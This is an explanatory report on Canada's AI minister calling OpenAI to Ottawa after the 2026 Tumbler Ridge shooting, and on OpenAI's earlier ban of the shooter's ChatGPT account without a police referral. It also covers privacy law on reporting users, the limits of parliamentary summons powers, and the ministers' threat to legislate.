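# Canada's AI minister and OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting: the summons of February 2026 and its results

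## What led Canada's AI minister to call in OpenAI?

In February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, called senior safety staff from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, to a meeting in Ottawa. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned a user in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. On 10 February that user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Solomon called the meeting request a summons, but it was a minister's request, not a court order. He and his cabinet colleagues wanted to know how OpenAI decides when to report a dangerous user, and they said they would legislate if it did not change its safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, became involved in the dispute in March, and in June the government introduced a bill that would regulate AI chatbots as well as social media.

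### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, has a detachment in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people. According to B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), the detachment received a report of an active shooter at the town's secondary school at about 1:20 p.m. on 10 February. Officers arrived within two minutes and soon found the shooter dead, apparently by suicide. She was Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old resident. Before going to the school, she had killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. At the school she killed five students, aged 12 and 13, and an education assistant. Two days later, B.C. RCMP named all eight victims in *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

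Published death tolls differ slightly. Those that give nine dead include the shooter, and the first police figure was higher still because officers believed that a badly wounded victim had died, when she had survived. Many news reports repeated a figure of about 25 injured, which began as a police count of people with possible injuries. B.C. RCMP reported the next day that staff at the local clinic had found no discernible physical injuries in the people they assessed. A 12-year-old and a 19-year-old were flown to hospital in serious condition.

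### What OpenAI did with the account in June 2025

OpenAI uses software to scan ChatGPT for misuse, including use that might further violence. In June 2025, the software flagged Van Rootselaar's account, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She had described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot over several days, The Wall Street Journal reported in *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

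After the software flagged the account, OpenAI staff reviewed it. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, later described the procedure in a letter to Solomon. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the case warranted a referral to the police on the company's own initiative (O'Leary, 2026). Breaking the policies is enough for a ban, but the threshold for a referral is much higher, so the company could shut an account for violent content without telling anyone outside.

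About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to the Wall Street Journal. Some of them read the conversations as a sign of possible violence in the real world and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and made no referral. (The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.)

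OpenAI refers a case to the police only if it meets the company's threshold, which it described to the Vancouver station 1130 NewsRadio as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It said the activity on the account did not appear to show such a risk. To meet the threshold, a risk must be credible as well as close in time. Someone who writes about shootings for days may be inventing a story, dwelling on a fantasy or preparing an attack, and credibility depends on which of these they are doing. In its February statements, OpenAI did not distinguish between the two conditions or explain which had decided this case.

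OpenAI also worded the test differently at different times. Its blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August, two months after the ban, described a small team of reviewers who could ban accounts. It said the company "may" refer a case to law enforcement if the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary, writing after the shooting, said that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Risk, threat and planning differ somewhat, because a person can pose a risk long before planning anything. All three versions include the word "imminent", and the ministers' complaint later focused largely on that word and on "credible".

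OpenAI also explained why it kept its threshold high, telling the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the danger of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. This is a real concern for a service with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent things without meaning them. But OpenAI had worked out this argument by itself, and no Canadian authority had helped set or apply the threshold.

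### From the shooting to the front page

OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the attack, and the days it took to do so later became a separate grievance in British Columbia. By coincidence, the company had meetings booked with the provincial government that week because it was considering opening an office in the province. Premier David Eby gave reporters a timeline of the meetings, which iNFOnews.ca published. Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, met OpenAI at about 1:30 p.m. on 10 February to discuss regulation. Meghan Sali, Eby's principal secretary, met the company on 11 February, a couple of hours after police had named Van Rootselaar. Eby said the company mentioned nothing of concern at either meeting.

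OpenAI's first silence means little, because the meeting began about ten minutes after the first call to the police, when nobody at the company could have connected the news to an account. The second is harder to dismiss because the shooter's name was public by then, although the OpenAI representatives who came to discuss an office may not have known what the company's investigators knew. The next day, 12 February, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP, and an official responsible for policing put the two in touch. Global News reported that, according to the provincial government, OpenAI did not tell any member of the government that it might have evidence about the shootings.

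On 13 February, B.C. RCMP announced in *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that a specialized team was assessing the shooter's "online activity and digital footprint" and that investigators were reviewing her earlier dealings with police. The announcement did not mention ChatGPT.

The public learned of the account on Friday 20 February, when the Wall Street Journal reported on it. OpenAI confirmed the outline of the report within hours. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), OpenAI had investigated the account over possible violent intentions and banned it in June 2025. It had considered a referral but decided the conversations did not warrant one. After the shooting, it "proactively reached out" to the RCMP. The RCMP confirmed the contact on Saturday, saying only that it came "after the incident", according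 to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

By that weekend, OpenAI had admitted that it banned the account, decided the activity did not meet its threshold for alerting the police, and did not alert them. The rest, including the dozen employees, their disagreement and the appeal to the leadership, came from the Journal's unnamed sources. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI and the police investigation had read the conversations. The ministers who called the company in were questioning its judgment without having seen them. As late as 26 February, the company had not shared their contents with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

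### What has come out since about the June 2025 decision

Much of what people now say about the decision emerged later in 2026, mostly through lawsuits, so Solomon did not have it in February. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision.

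This allegation goes well beyond the Journal's report, which described a divided group in which some members wanted to call the police. The allegation is that the specialists recommended telling the police and that executives concerned about the company's image rejected the recommendation. The evidence for the executives' role is thin so far. One complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone in his chain of command "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes this but cannot yet show it from direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no role. The parts of Kwon's statement that Bond quotes do not address whether the investigators wanted to tell the police.

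If they did, and if they used the word "credible", then OpenAI's staff and leaders probably disagreed about whether the threat was imminent. Later evidence gives the company some support on that point. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack, which police had at first believed to be the work of one person. Prosecutors say the two discussed preparations in messages that began in November 2025, five months after the ban. In June 2025 the attack was still eight months away, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. This can be read as a defence of the decision or as a criticism of the test, since a threshold based on imminence will tend to miss someone who moves toward violence slowly. OpenAI has since loosened the threshold.

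The conversations themselves emerged later, when the magazine Mother Jones published details in September. Solomon's office said he had not previously known of the specific exchanges (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). OpenAI went to court to keep the logs secret and lost (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

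### The minister who had promised less regulation

Solomon was an unlikely person to threaten an AI company. He had spent most of his career in broadcasting, hosting political programmes on the CBC and CTV networks and on talk radio, and then became publisher of GZERO Media, a world affairs site. He won a Toronto seat for the governing Liberal Party in April 2025, and on 13 May Prime Minister Mark Carney made him Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation.

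Solomon gave his first speech as AI minister in June 2025, the same month OpenAI banned the account. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy could benefit from AI. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) lists his other priorities: building up Canadian AI companies, getting more businesses to use the technology, and securing Canadians' trust in it and sovereignty over it. Solomon believed that international attempts to constrain AI had not worked, that the United States and China were unwilling to accept any constraints, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone.

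BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* described the speech as a shift away from the previous Liberal government's efforts to balance regulation against economic benefit. That government's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required AI companies to monitor their systems for safety problems and misuse and to take measures to prevent harm, Global News reported in *Minister 'disappointed' in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026). The bill died in Parliament ahead of the 2025 election. Solomon called it "not gone" but did not replace it, and by February 2026 the national AI strategy he had first promised for late 2025 was also behind schedule. Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner pointed out that Canada had enacted no meaningful AI rules since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

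The summons was notable because Solomon, who had played down regulation, was now demanding that a foreign company account for its internal safety rules when Canada had no AI law of its own to hold it to. The demand was also awkward because he was asking why the company had not given a user's private conversations to the police, after saying in the June speech that his focus in regulation would be data protection and privacy.

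Solomon denied that he had changed course, and the speech partly supports him. In it, he had said that regulation was about making sure "that the horse doesn't kick people in the face", rather than putting a saddle on a "bucking bronco". After the Ottawa meeting, he told BetaKit that a law requiring reports to police would not conflict with the "light, tight, right" regulation he had promised. He said the government's approach was the same but "the urgency has changed".

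After the news broke, the minister contacted OpenAI over the weekend of 21 and 22 February for more information and asked to meet its "senior safety team", The Canadian Press (2026) reported. On Monday the 23rd he told reporters that he was deeply disturbed by the reports and that the team would come on Tuesday to explain "their safety protocols and their thresholds of escalation to police". He would not say whether the government intended to regulate chatbots, only that all options were on the table.

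## Could the minister compel OpenAI to come, or to report users to police?

The minister could do neither. "I have summoned the senior safety team," Solomon told reporters, according to AM 590 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI safety representatives summoned to Canada after school shooting*. A Canadian minister has no general power to order a private company's staff to a meeting, though "summoned" sounds like a legal order. Courts and Parliament have that kind of power. OpenAI could have refused and faced bad publicity but no penalty. The federal privacy law allowed the company to tell the police about some dangerous users but did not require it to.

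### Request, court order and committee summons

A court order is binding, and a judge can punish someone who ignores it. Solomon's request had no such legal force. O'Leary fairly described his role when she wrote to him two days after the meeting and thanked him for "convening" it.

Committees of the House of Commons do have the power to compel. They normally invite witnesses, but the House tells prospective witnesses that a committee may summon someone who declines. Under *Committee Powers*, a chapter of the House's procedural manual, the committee adopts a motion naming the person and a date, time and place, the chair signs the summons, and a bailiff delivers it. A committee also has very broad power to order a company to produce papers. Companies sometimes object that they have a duty to protect personal information in the papers, but under the House's rules this objection does not limit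 the committee's power. The committee may agree to read the papers in private. In principle, a committee could therefore have demanded the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which the ministers had not seen.

Committees cannot punish anyone who defies them. They can only report the matter to the full House, which can reprimand the person or, in theory, imprison them until the parliamentary session ends. The House has historically had no power to impose fines, according to the House of Commons' *Privileges and Immunities*, and it has rarely used the powers it has. In April 2024 it called in Kristian Firth, a government contractor, and publicly rebuked him, using that power for the first time since 1913, according to *Being called to appear at the Bar*, by the lawyers Sandilands and Holland.

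The border was the more important limit for OpenAI. A committee can summon anyone in Canada but nobody abroad, and it can order only papers that are in Canada. OpenAI's safety team was in the United States. If its records of the case were there too, a committee could not have forced the company to hand them over.

Canadian MPs had already run into this limit with another American technology company. The Commons heritage committee wanted to hear from Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, but the company replied that it did not need to obey a summons. The committee's clerk agreed that a summons to a foreign citizen "has no effect", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. That wording was loose, since the manual's test is a person's location rather than their citizenship. Because Clegg's attendance would be voluntary, Meta could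 bargain over the terms, and it offered to send him if the committee framed the meeting as an invitation to work together. The committee then gave its study a new title, taken word for word from its motion, and the clerk thought Clegg had perhaps found the new framing "unpalatable".

A committee can try to enforce a summons to someone abroad if that person later enters Canada. Another clerk explained this to MPs in a discussion that touched on Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as openparliament.ca records. By the same logic, a committee could have tried to enforce a summons against the OpenAI staff who travelled to Ottawa on 24 February while they were there. It would have needed a motion and a bailiff ready in time, and OpenAI would then have had good reason not to send anyone again.

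It is unclear whether any committee called OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge. Two committees were already studying AI. The ethics committee had heard from Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, but he appeared as an individual in January, before the shooting (transcript on openparliament.ca). The industry committee heard evidence on AI on 9 March, less than two weeks after the Ottawa meeting. Its witnesses included several academics and the head of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*).

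Committees also usually question witnesses in public, can put them under oath, and publish a transcript. A minister who invites a company to a meeting does not have to do any of this. Solomon's approach was faster, and probably easier for OpenAI to accept, but the public had to rely on what each side chose to say afterwards.

### What the privacy law allowed

The Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, governed OpenAI's choice in June 2025. It covers how private companies handle personal information. It was last amended in March 2025, so the current wording applied when OpenAI banned the account.

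Under PIPEDA, a company normally needs a person's consent before it passes on their information. Under section 7(3), it "may" do so without the person's knowledge or consent "only if" one of the listed exceptions applies. Two of those exceptions fit a case like this one.

Under paragraph (d), a company can go to a government institution on its own initiative. It must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information relates to a breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed". (The same paragraph also covers suspicions about national security.)

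Under paragraph (e), a company can give information to someone who needs it because of "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual". If the person the information is about is alive, the company must tell them in writing, without delay, that it has disclosed the information.

Both paragraphs use the word "may", so a company that meets the conditions can lawfully call the police but does not break PIPEDA if it stays silent. Global News pointed out the same word in the week of the Ottawa meeting and reported that the law leaves any further decision to the company, which is how internal thresholds like OpenAI's come about.

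Canadian law can turn this kind of permission into a duty. The country's money-laundering law requires some businesses to file reports, and PIPEDA lets them do so without the customer's consent. PIPEDA also allows any disclosure "required by law", but it does not itself require a company to report a customer who seems violent. The ministers' threat to legislate suggests that they knew of no other law that did, since they would otherwise have had good reason to accuse OpenAI of breaking it.

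PIPEDA also lets a company disclose information to comply with a warrant or court order, or when a government institution requests it and identifies its legal authority to obtain it. These provisions could not have helped in June 2025, because only OpenAI knew then that the account was worrying, and police cannot request information about an account they don't know exists. Police could have learned of it from the company's records only if OpenAI had decided to tell them.

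### Would a referral in June 2025 have been lawful?

OpenAI could probably have reported Van Rootselaar to police lawfully if it believed the threat was real. The suspected-offence exception is the better fit. It required only reasonable grounds to believe that her conversations related to a crime about to happen, not proof that she would attack anyone. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that its investigators concluded she posed a credible threat to real people. If they did, that conclusion would have been strong support for such a belief.

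The phrase "about to be" is a difficulty because it concerns timing, much as "imminent" does in OpenAI's own threshold, and the attack was eight months away. A lawyer for a user who was reported could argue that undated violent scenarios do not describe a crime that is about to happen. That argument has some force if, as OpenAI says, its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, but it is much weaker on the plaintiffs' account.

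The emergency exception would have been harder to use. OpenAI would have had to explain what the emergency was on that day in June and who needed the information because of it. It would also have had to write promptly to Van Rootselaar to say that it had passed on her information. A company might hesitate to send that letter to someone it thought dangerous, particularly if the police had not yet acted.

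These difficulties were gone by the evening of 10 February 2026. The crime had happened, so the suspected-offence exception plainly applied, and the emergency exception's duty to notify the user does not extend to someone who has died. OpenAI took time to reach the RCMP, but PIPEDA gave it no good reason to wait once it had connected the shooter to the account.

The ministers were pressing OpenAI to report more users, but the words "only if" in PIPEDA limit which users a company can report without their consent. OpenAI could have dropped its insistence on an imminent attack and still had reasonable grounds in many cases. A policy of reporting everyone who writes about shootings for several days, though, would include novelists and people with morbid fantasies, and for many of them the company could not show reasonable grounds to believe that a crime was coming. To report those users, OpenAI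 would need their consent, perhaps through its terms of service, or Parliament would have to change the law.

### Would the bills that died have changed this?

The most relevant earlier proposals were the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was part of Bill C-27, and Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act. Both died before the April 2025 election, which was two months before OpenAI banned the account. There is little to suggest that the police would have received a call had either been in force.

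The AI bill would have required monitoring for misuse and acting to prevent harm, and OpenAI could have argued that it already did both in June 2025. A duty to prevent harm might push a company towards calling the police, but it doesn't specifically require that.

The bill's effect would have depended heavily on regulations that had not yet been written. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer and a critic of the bill, called it "just an outline of a bill with everything being left to regulation", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). He was complaining that businesses could not tell what the government was going to regulate. The missing detail also makes it hard to claim now that the bill would have forced a referral. Even if Parliament had passed it early in 2025, the government would have had only a few months to write the regulations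 before OpenAI's staff were debating this account.

The online harms bill looks even less promising. It mainly targeted harmful content that users post on social media for others to see, so Van Rootselaar's private exchanges with a chatbot may well have fallen outside it.

The AI bill might have made more difference to Solomon's own position. Sookman also objected that it concentrated regulatory authority in one ministry, the industry ministry. But that would have given the government some official standing to question an AI company about its safety practices. Without it, Solomon had to ask for a meeting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist said the real lesson of the episode was that companies disclosed so little about their safety policies that a minister had to meet executives to find out what they were. Geist wanted the law to make companies publish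 their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to police.

### What the ministers could use instead

Publicity was the only pressure Solomon could apply at once. OpenAI had already confirmed that it had banned the killer's account without telling police, and a refusal to come to Ottawa would have led the news. The company also had reason to want good relations with Canadian governments, since it had been talking to British Columbia about opening an office there. Solomon later said he had told the company that it must "protect our children or the hammer comes down", according to rdnewsnow, a local news site in Alberta.

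Access to the Canadian market gave ministers less leverage. OpenAI has many users in Canada and would not want to lose them, but ministers would most likely have needed a new law to shut the company out or attach conditions to its business. Sookman told the industry committee that Canada "is not the most important market" for technology companies, and that rules unique to Canada would slow the arrival of AI products. He has negotiated technology contracts for decades and was arguing against heavy regulation in general, not discussing OpenAI, but his point about size is hard to dispute. He also suggested that Canada could get around this problem by copying laws that American states have already passed, because companies have to obey those in their largest market anyway.

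That left legislation, which, unlike the summons, could change PIPEDA's "may" to "must". The politics were favourable. Global News reported that Rempel Garner, though critical of the government's record, said the Conservatives were willing to work with it on "smart policy", and that Don Davies, the interim leader of the left-wing New Democrats, called the government's pace "glacial".

OpenAI also had grounds to doubt the threat of legislation. Two bills had already failed, and a new law would take months at best. Solomon, the minister now threatening a third bill, had spent his first months in office promising less regulation. Jennifer Raso, a law professor at McGill University, told Global News that ministers should see themselves as the people responsible for regulating ChatGPT. Summoning a company to Ottawa after a mass shooting seemed to her "too little, too late". OpenAI still came to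 Ottawa the day after Solomon announced the summons.

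## What happened at the Ottawa meeting of 24 February 2026?

On the evening of Tuesday 24 February, four federal ministers and a parliamentary secretary (an MP who assists a minister) met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa. Solomon said afterwards that the company had offered no "substantial new safety measures". OpenAI described a "frank discussion" and promised an update within days. The next morning Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would make changes if the company did not make them very quickly. The meeting was private, so outsiders know of it from the two sides' statements, the ministers' remarks to reporters and the letter O'Leary sent two days later.

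### From Saturday to Tuesday evening

Solomon first responded in public on Saturday 21 February, the day after the Wall Street Journal's report. His statement, issued late that afternoon, already contained the phrase "all options are on the table", which the journalist Dale Smith quoted scornfully in *Roundup* (2026), a post on the political blog Routine Proceedings. Solomon and his staff both contacted OpenAI that weekend, according to *Minister to meet with OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Taylor, 2026).

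Solomon announced the summons on Monday. A photograph in The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026) shows him with reporters in the foyer of the House of Commons before Question Period, the daily session in which MPs question ministers. He said he had called the safety team "from OpenAI in the United States" and was working with colleagues in justice, public safety and Canadian Heritage, the department preparing new online safety measures. When reporters asked how Tumbler Ridge might change the government's plans, he said only that it would "make sure Canadians are kept safe", according to *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026).

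In April Solomon told senators that "within 48 hours, we summoned OpenAI to Ottawa", according to the transcript in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not say when the 48 hours began. If he was counting from the Journal's report, the weekend contact roughly fits that period, but the public summons came on the third day and the meeting on the fourth. The meeting took place two weeks after the shooting.

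OpenAI had at least twelve days before the meeting to consider what it might do differently, though at most three of them came after the first contact, which is little time to rewrite a safety policy. The company must have connected the shooter to the banned account by 12 February, when it asked British Columbia for a contact at the RCMP.

Solomon's office told reporters that he would not speak to them after Tuesday's meeting because it was due to start so late, according to Ljunggren (2026), in *Canada to press OpenAI safety officials in wake of school shooting*. Ministers spoke to the press on their way into cabinet earlier that day and on their way into a meeting of Liberal MPs on Wednesday morning. In between, Solomon issued a written statement, which Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) was quoting by 10:20 p.m. Ottawa time.

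### Who was in the room

The first reports listed too few ministers. CFJC Today's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026), a Canadian Press story from Tuesday, named only two of Solomon's colleagues, Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree and Culture Minister Marc Miller. The agency's story the next day, CFJC Today's *Ministers raise prospect of new AI safety regulations as shooting questions mount* (2026), added Fraser. In her letter, O'Leary thanked all four ministers and parliamentary secretary Taleeb Noormohamed, who also took part. Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, later confirmed the four ministers' attendance in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2026).

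Between them, the four ministers were responsible for most of what the government could change. Solomon was in charge of updating PIPEDA, the privacy law. Miller was leading the work on online harms, Fraser was responsible for criminal law, and Anandasangaree's portfolio included the RCMP.

The attendees from OpenAI are much harder to identify, because O'Leary named everyone from the government but nobody from her own company. Bloomberg called them "senior OpenAI leaders", and other outlets described them as representatives, senior officials or members of the safety team. O'Leary signed the letter and wrote of "our meeting", but she was writing for the company, so she may not have attended.

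The names would help in judging how much the ministers could have learned. A policy executive could explain the company's rules and negotiate over them. An investigator could also have explained how reviewers apply those rules to a difficult account. The difference matters more since September, when plaintiffs alleged that executives had overruled OpenAI's investigators. If one of those investigators was at the meeting, that person could have told the ministers whether the allegation was true, although the ministers had decided not to discuss the case.

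### What the ministers wanted and what OpenAI brought

Solomon had already asked about protocols and thresholds. Before the meeting he said he also wanted to know "what the technology does and what the human process does" when the company perceives a threat, Ljunggren reported. This was a sensible question, because in June 2025 the software had flagged the account and people had then decided not to report it, a decision that better software would not have changed.

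OpenAI seems to have answered at least some of this. Anandasangaree said on Wednesday that the company had been transparent about its practices (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*). Solomon had said that he wanted Canadians to understand what OpenAI does and to have "some transparency", but the ministers passed on very little of what they heard. The remarks that reporters quoted do not include how many accounts go to human review, how many OpenAI refers to police, or who in the company makes the final decision.

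In a statement that night, Solomon said Canadians expected companies to escalate "credible warning signs of serious violence" promptly, and that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Ljunggren (2026) reports in *Canadian officials express disappointment to OpenAI representatives in wake of school shooting* that the ministers had expressed disappointment at the lack of new measures, and that OpenAI had said it would return shortly with proposals "tailored to the Canadian context".

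The Canadian Press reported on Wednesday that the disappointment was about OpenAI's decision not to warn police. The words that Reuters and Bloomberg quoted directly refer more narrowly to what the company brought to the meeting. These quotes are the better guide, particularly because the ministers had said they would not discuss the case itself.

On Tuesday evening, an OpenAI spokesperson told Global News that the company appreciated the "frank discussion on how to prevent tragedies like this". The spokesperson said that over the past several months OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and changed its protocol for referring violent cases to the police, and that it had heard the ministers' demand for further action "loud and clear". The spokesperson did not explain what the changes were, but O'Leary described some of them in her letter on Thursday.

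The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI was describing changes it had already made and Solomon was complaining that it had offered nothing new. It is not clear how much the company told the ministers about these changes, or whether they considered a looser referral protocol insubstantial because it was already in place. Solomon seems to have found the company complacent. He told the Senate in April that he had been disappointed with its self-regulation "when they said, 'We have our safety protocols.'"

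Solomon's stated expectations for the meeting also changed. On Monday he had publicly asked for an explanation. *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (Taylor, 2026) reports that by Wednesday he was saying ministers had also expected details of the thresholds and "some concrete solutions". He may have asked for proposals privately over the weekend. If he did not, OpenAI could fairly say that it had come to answer one question and was criticized for its response to another. Still, a company that had banned a future killer and kept quiet about her could have guessed that ministers would ask what it planned to change, and it was able to send written commitments two days after the meeting.

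The ministers made at least one specific request, for direct points of contact between OpenAI and Canadian police. O'Leary wrote in the letter that the company agreed to this "per the request of the Ministers". Solomon told the Senate in April that he thought it necessary because OpenAI's system had reported to the FBI rather than to local police. A direct line would save time once OpenAI had decided to make a referral, but it would not have helped in June 2025, when the company decided against one.

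### What the criminal investigation kept out

On his way into cabinet on Tuesday, before the meeting, Solomon said he did not know the details of the shooter's posts and was not seeking them from OpenAI. "We are not talking about any details of the case," he said, because it was a criminal investigation, CFJC Today reported. His statement that night said OpenAI had confirmed it was cooperating with the police and that the meeting had not gone into the details.

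Karadeglija reported in September that Solomon had not known about the specific conversations, but he had partly chosen not to know. That choice was defensible because Canadian ministers by convention keep out of individual police investigations, and a minister who privately obtained evidence from a company under scrutiny could have caused trouble for the RCMP or a later court case.

But it left the ministers without the information they needed to say what had gone wrong. If Van Rootselaar had described an actual plan, OpenAI's reviewers had misjudged her under their existing rules. If she had written violent scenarios with no target or date, the reviewers may have applied the rules correctly, and the rules were the problem. The conversations may also have contained nothing that set her apart from the many users who write such things and never hurt anyone.

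Reporters asked Fraser on Tuesday how the government could know what to change without knowing the details. He replied that the police were gathering them and that "there may be an opportunity to review what specifically took place". He said the government needed to know which conversations the police are "currently blind to". That is much broader than one account or one company's threshold. It could cover any private exchange with a chatbot that police might find useful, and Fraser did not specify a limit.

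By Wednesday Solomon was willing to say that "of course a failure occurred here", although he would not comment on whether OpenAI was to blame. "I mean, look what happened," he told reporters, according to Global News. The killings showed that someone who had come to OpenAI's attention was dangerous, and the company had not told the police about her. But the outcome alone does not show that a careful reviewer in June 2025 could have recognized how dangerous she was. To judge that, the ministers would have needed to see the conversations or hear from someone who had.

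The ministers also said little about what the police would have done with a referral. Police already knew of Van Rootselaar. Officers had earlier removed guns from her home, and the guns were later back in the house, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Crime experts cited in the report said that police or other authorities may have missed chances of their own. A referral from OpenAI might have led officers to look again at a household they already had reason to worry about, or it might have changed nothing. Anandasangaree, the minister responsible for the RCMP, said only that several issues around Tumbler Ridge concerned him and that he expected the investigation to provide answers, including from OpenAI.

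### Fraser's warning

Fraser made the clearest threat on Wednesday morning. He said the ministers had told OpenAI "in no uncertain terms" that they expected changes. If those were "not forthcoming very quickly", he said, "the government is going to be making changes".

News organizations reported this with different degrees of force. Reuters reported that Ottawa would use legislation to bring about the changes. AFP's *Canada warns OpenAI of new regulations over failure to flag mass shooter* (2026) reported that the government "would consider" new rules for chatbots. The headline of Osman's article for the business news site The Logic described ministers as threatening legislation, but the first paragraph described them as considering changes to the law. Fraser's quoted sentence does not mention a law, but it is hard to see what else he could have meant, since the government had no existing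 power to rewrite OpenAI's referral policy.

Solomon was less blunt, saying the ministers had told the company "we want to see some hard proposals, some concrete action" and would see very shortly what it had to offer. He repeated that all options were on the table. Global News reported that he was giving OpenAI the chance to report back in the coming days before ministers turned to legislation. Anandasangaree called the meeting "a critical first step" and said technology companies in general were not doing enough about the information they hold.

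Prime Minister Mark Carney had not yet been briefed on the meeting when reporters asked him about it that day. Ministers who attended had already warned OpenAI. Carney said he had sat with the families in Tumbler Ridge and that "anything that anyone could have done to prevent that tragedy" must be done. He said the government would explore the matter "to the full lengths of the law" and be "very transparent about that process". His remarks were sympathetic to his ministers but did not commit him to a bill.

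### What the ministers left open

Nobody publicly set a date by which OpenAI's new safeguards had to be working. Fraser's "very quickly" and Solomon's "very shortly" could have meant a few days or several weeks. OpenAI had promised an update "in the coming days", so the only announced timetable was for more proposals.

The ministers did not name a bill either. Osman reported that the government was drafting two bills that might be suitable, one on privacy and one on online harms, but had not decided whether either would cover chatbots. Miller had said on Tuesday that legislation was needed to make platforms behave responsibly, "but what that looks like is still to be determined". Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* noted that it was unclear what the government's changes might be. No minister mentioned a fine or any other penalty in the remarks that reporters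 quoted.

The ministers told Global News that any government action would focus on the threshold for alerting police. Solomon wanted OpenAI to write a new policy for deciding when to report a threat. Fraser saw "systemic issues" in its protocols and pointed to how it assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent. But he also said that these assessments could prevent tragedies "if properly administered", which sounds more like a complaint about how OpenAI applied its test than about the test itself. The government might write a new test into law if it thinks OpenAI's is wrong, but it would be more likely to want audits or an outside regulator if it thinks the company applied a good test badly. The ministers had not said which they intended.

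Ministers had a practical reason to be vague the morning after the meeting, because promising a particular law would have committed them to something their own party had already found difficult. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press that a reporting law was possible but "really hard to write" without side effects. She said the government had considered a duty to report to police in 2021 but had not acted on it after significant pushback.

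The vagueness also made the warning harder to enforce. OpenAI could not know what would be enough to avoid legislation, and the public had no agreed standard for judging the company's next offer. The ministers could reject almost any proposal as inadequate, or accept a modest one and say the pressure had worked.

Solomon told BetaKit that the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic, which also run large chatbots, about when they go to the police, but that it intended to. He met Anthropic's senior leadership on 14 April and told the Senate the same day that the subjects included how the company escalates safety concerns. OpenAI's promises would not bind other companies, so if the government wanted a rule for every chatbot, it would have to write one that companies with different products and review systems could all follow.

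### The complaint that the government had been slow

Opposition politicians and academics asked that Wednesday why the government was threatening a law when it could have passed one already. Jennifer Raso called the summons "too little, too late". Don Davies of the New Democrats said that online threats and intimidation had gone on for years, that the government had been "fully aware" of them, and that it had been negligent in failing to act.

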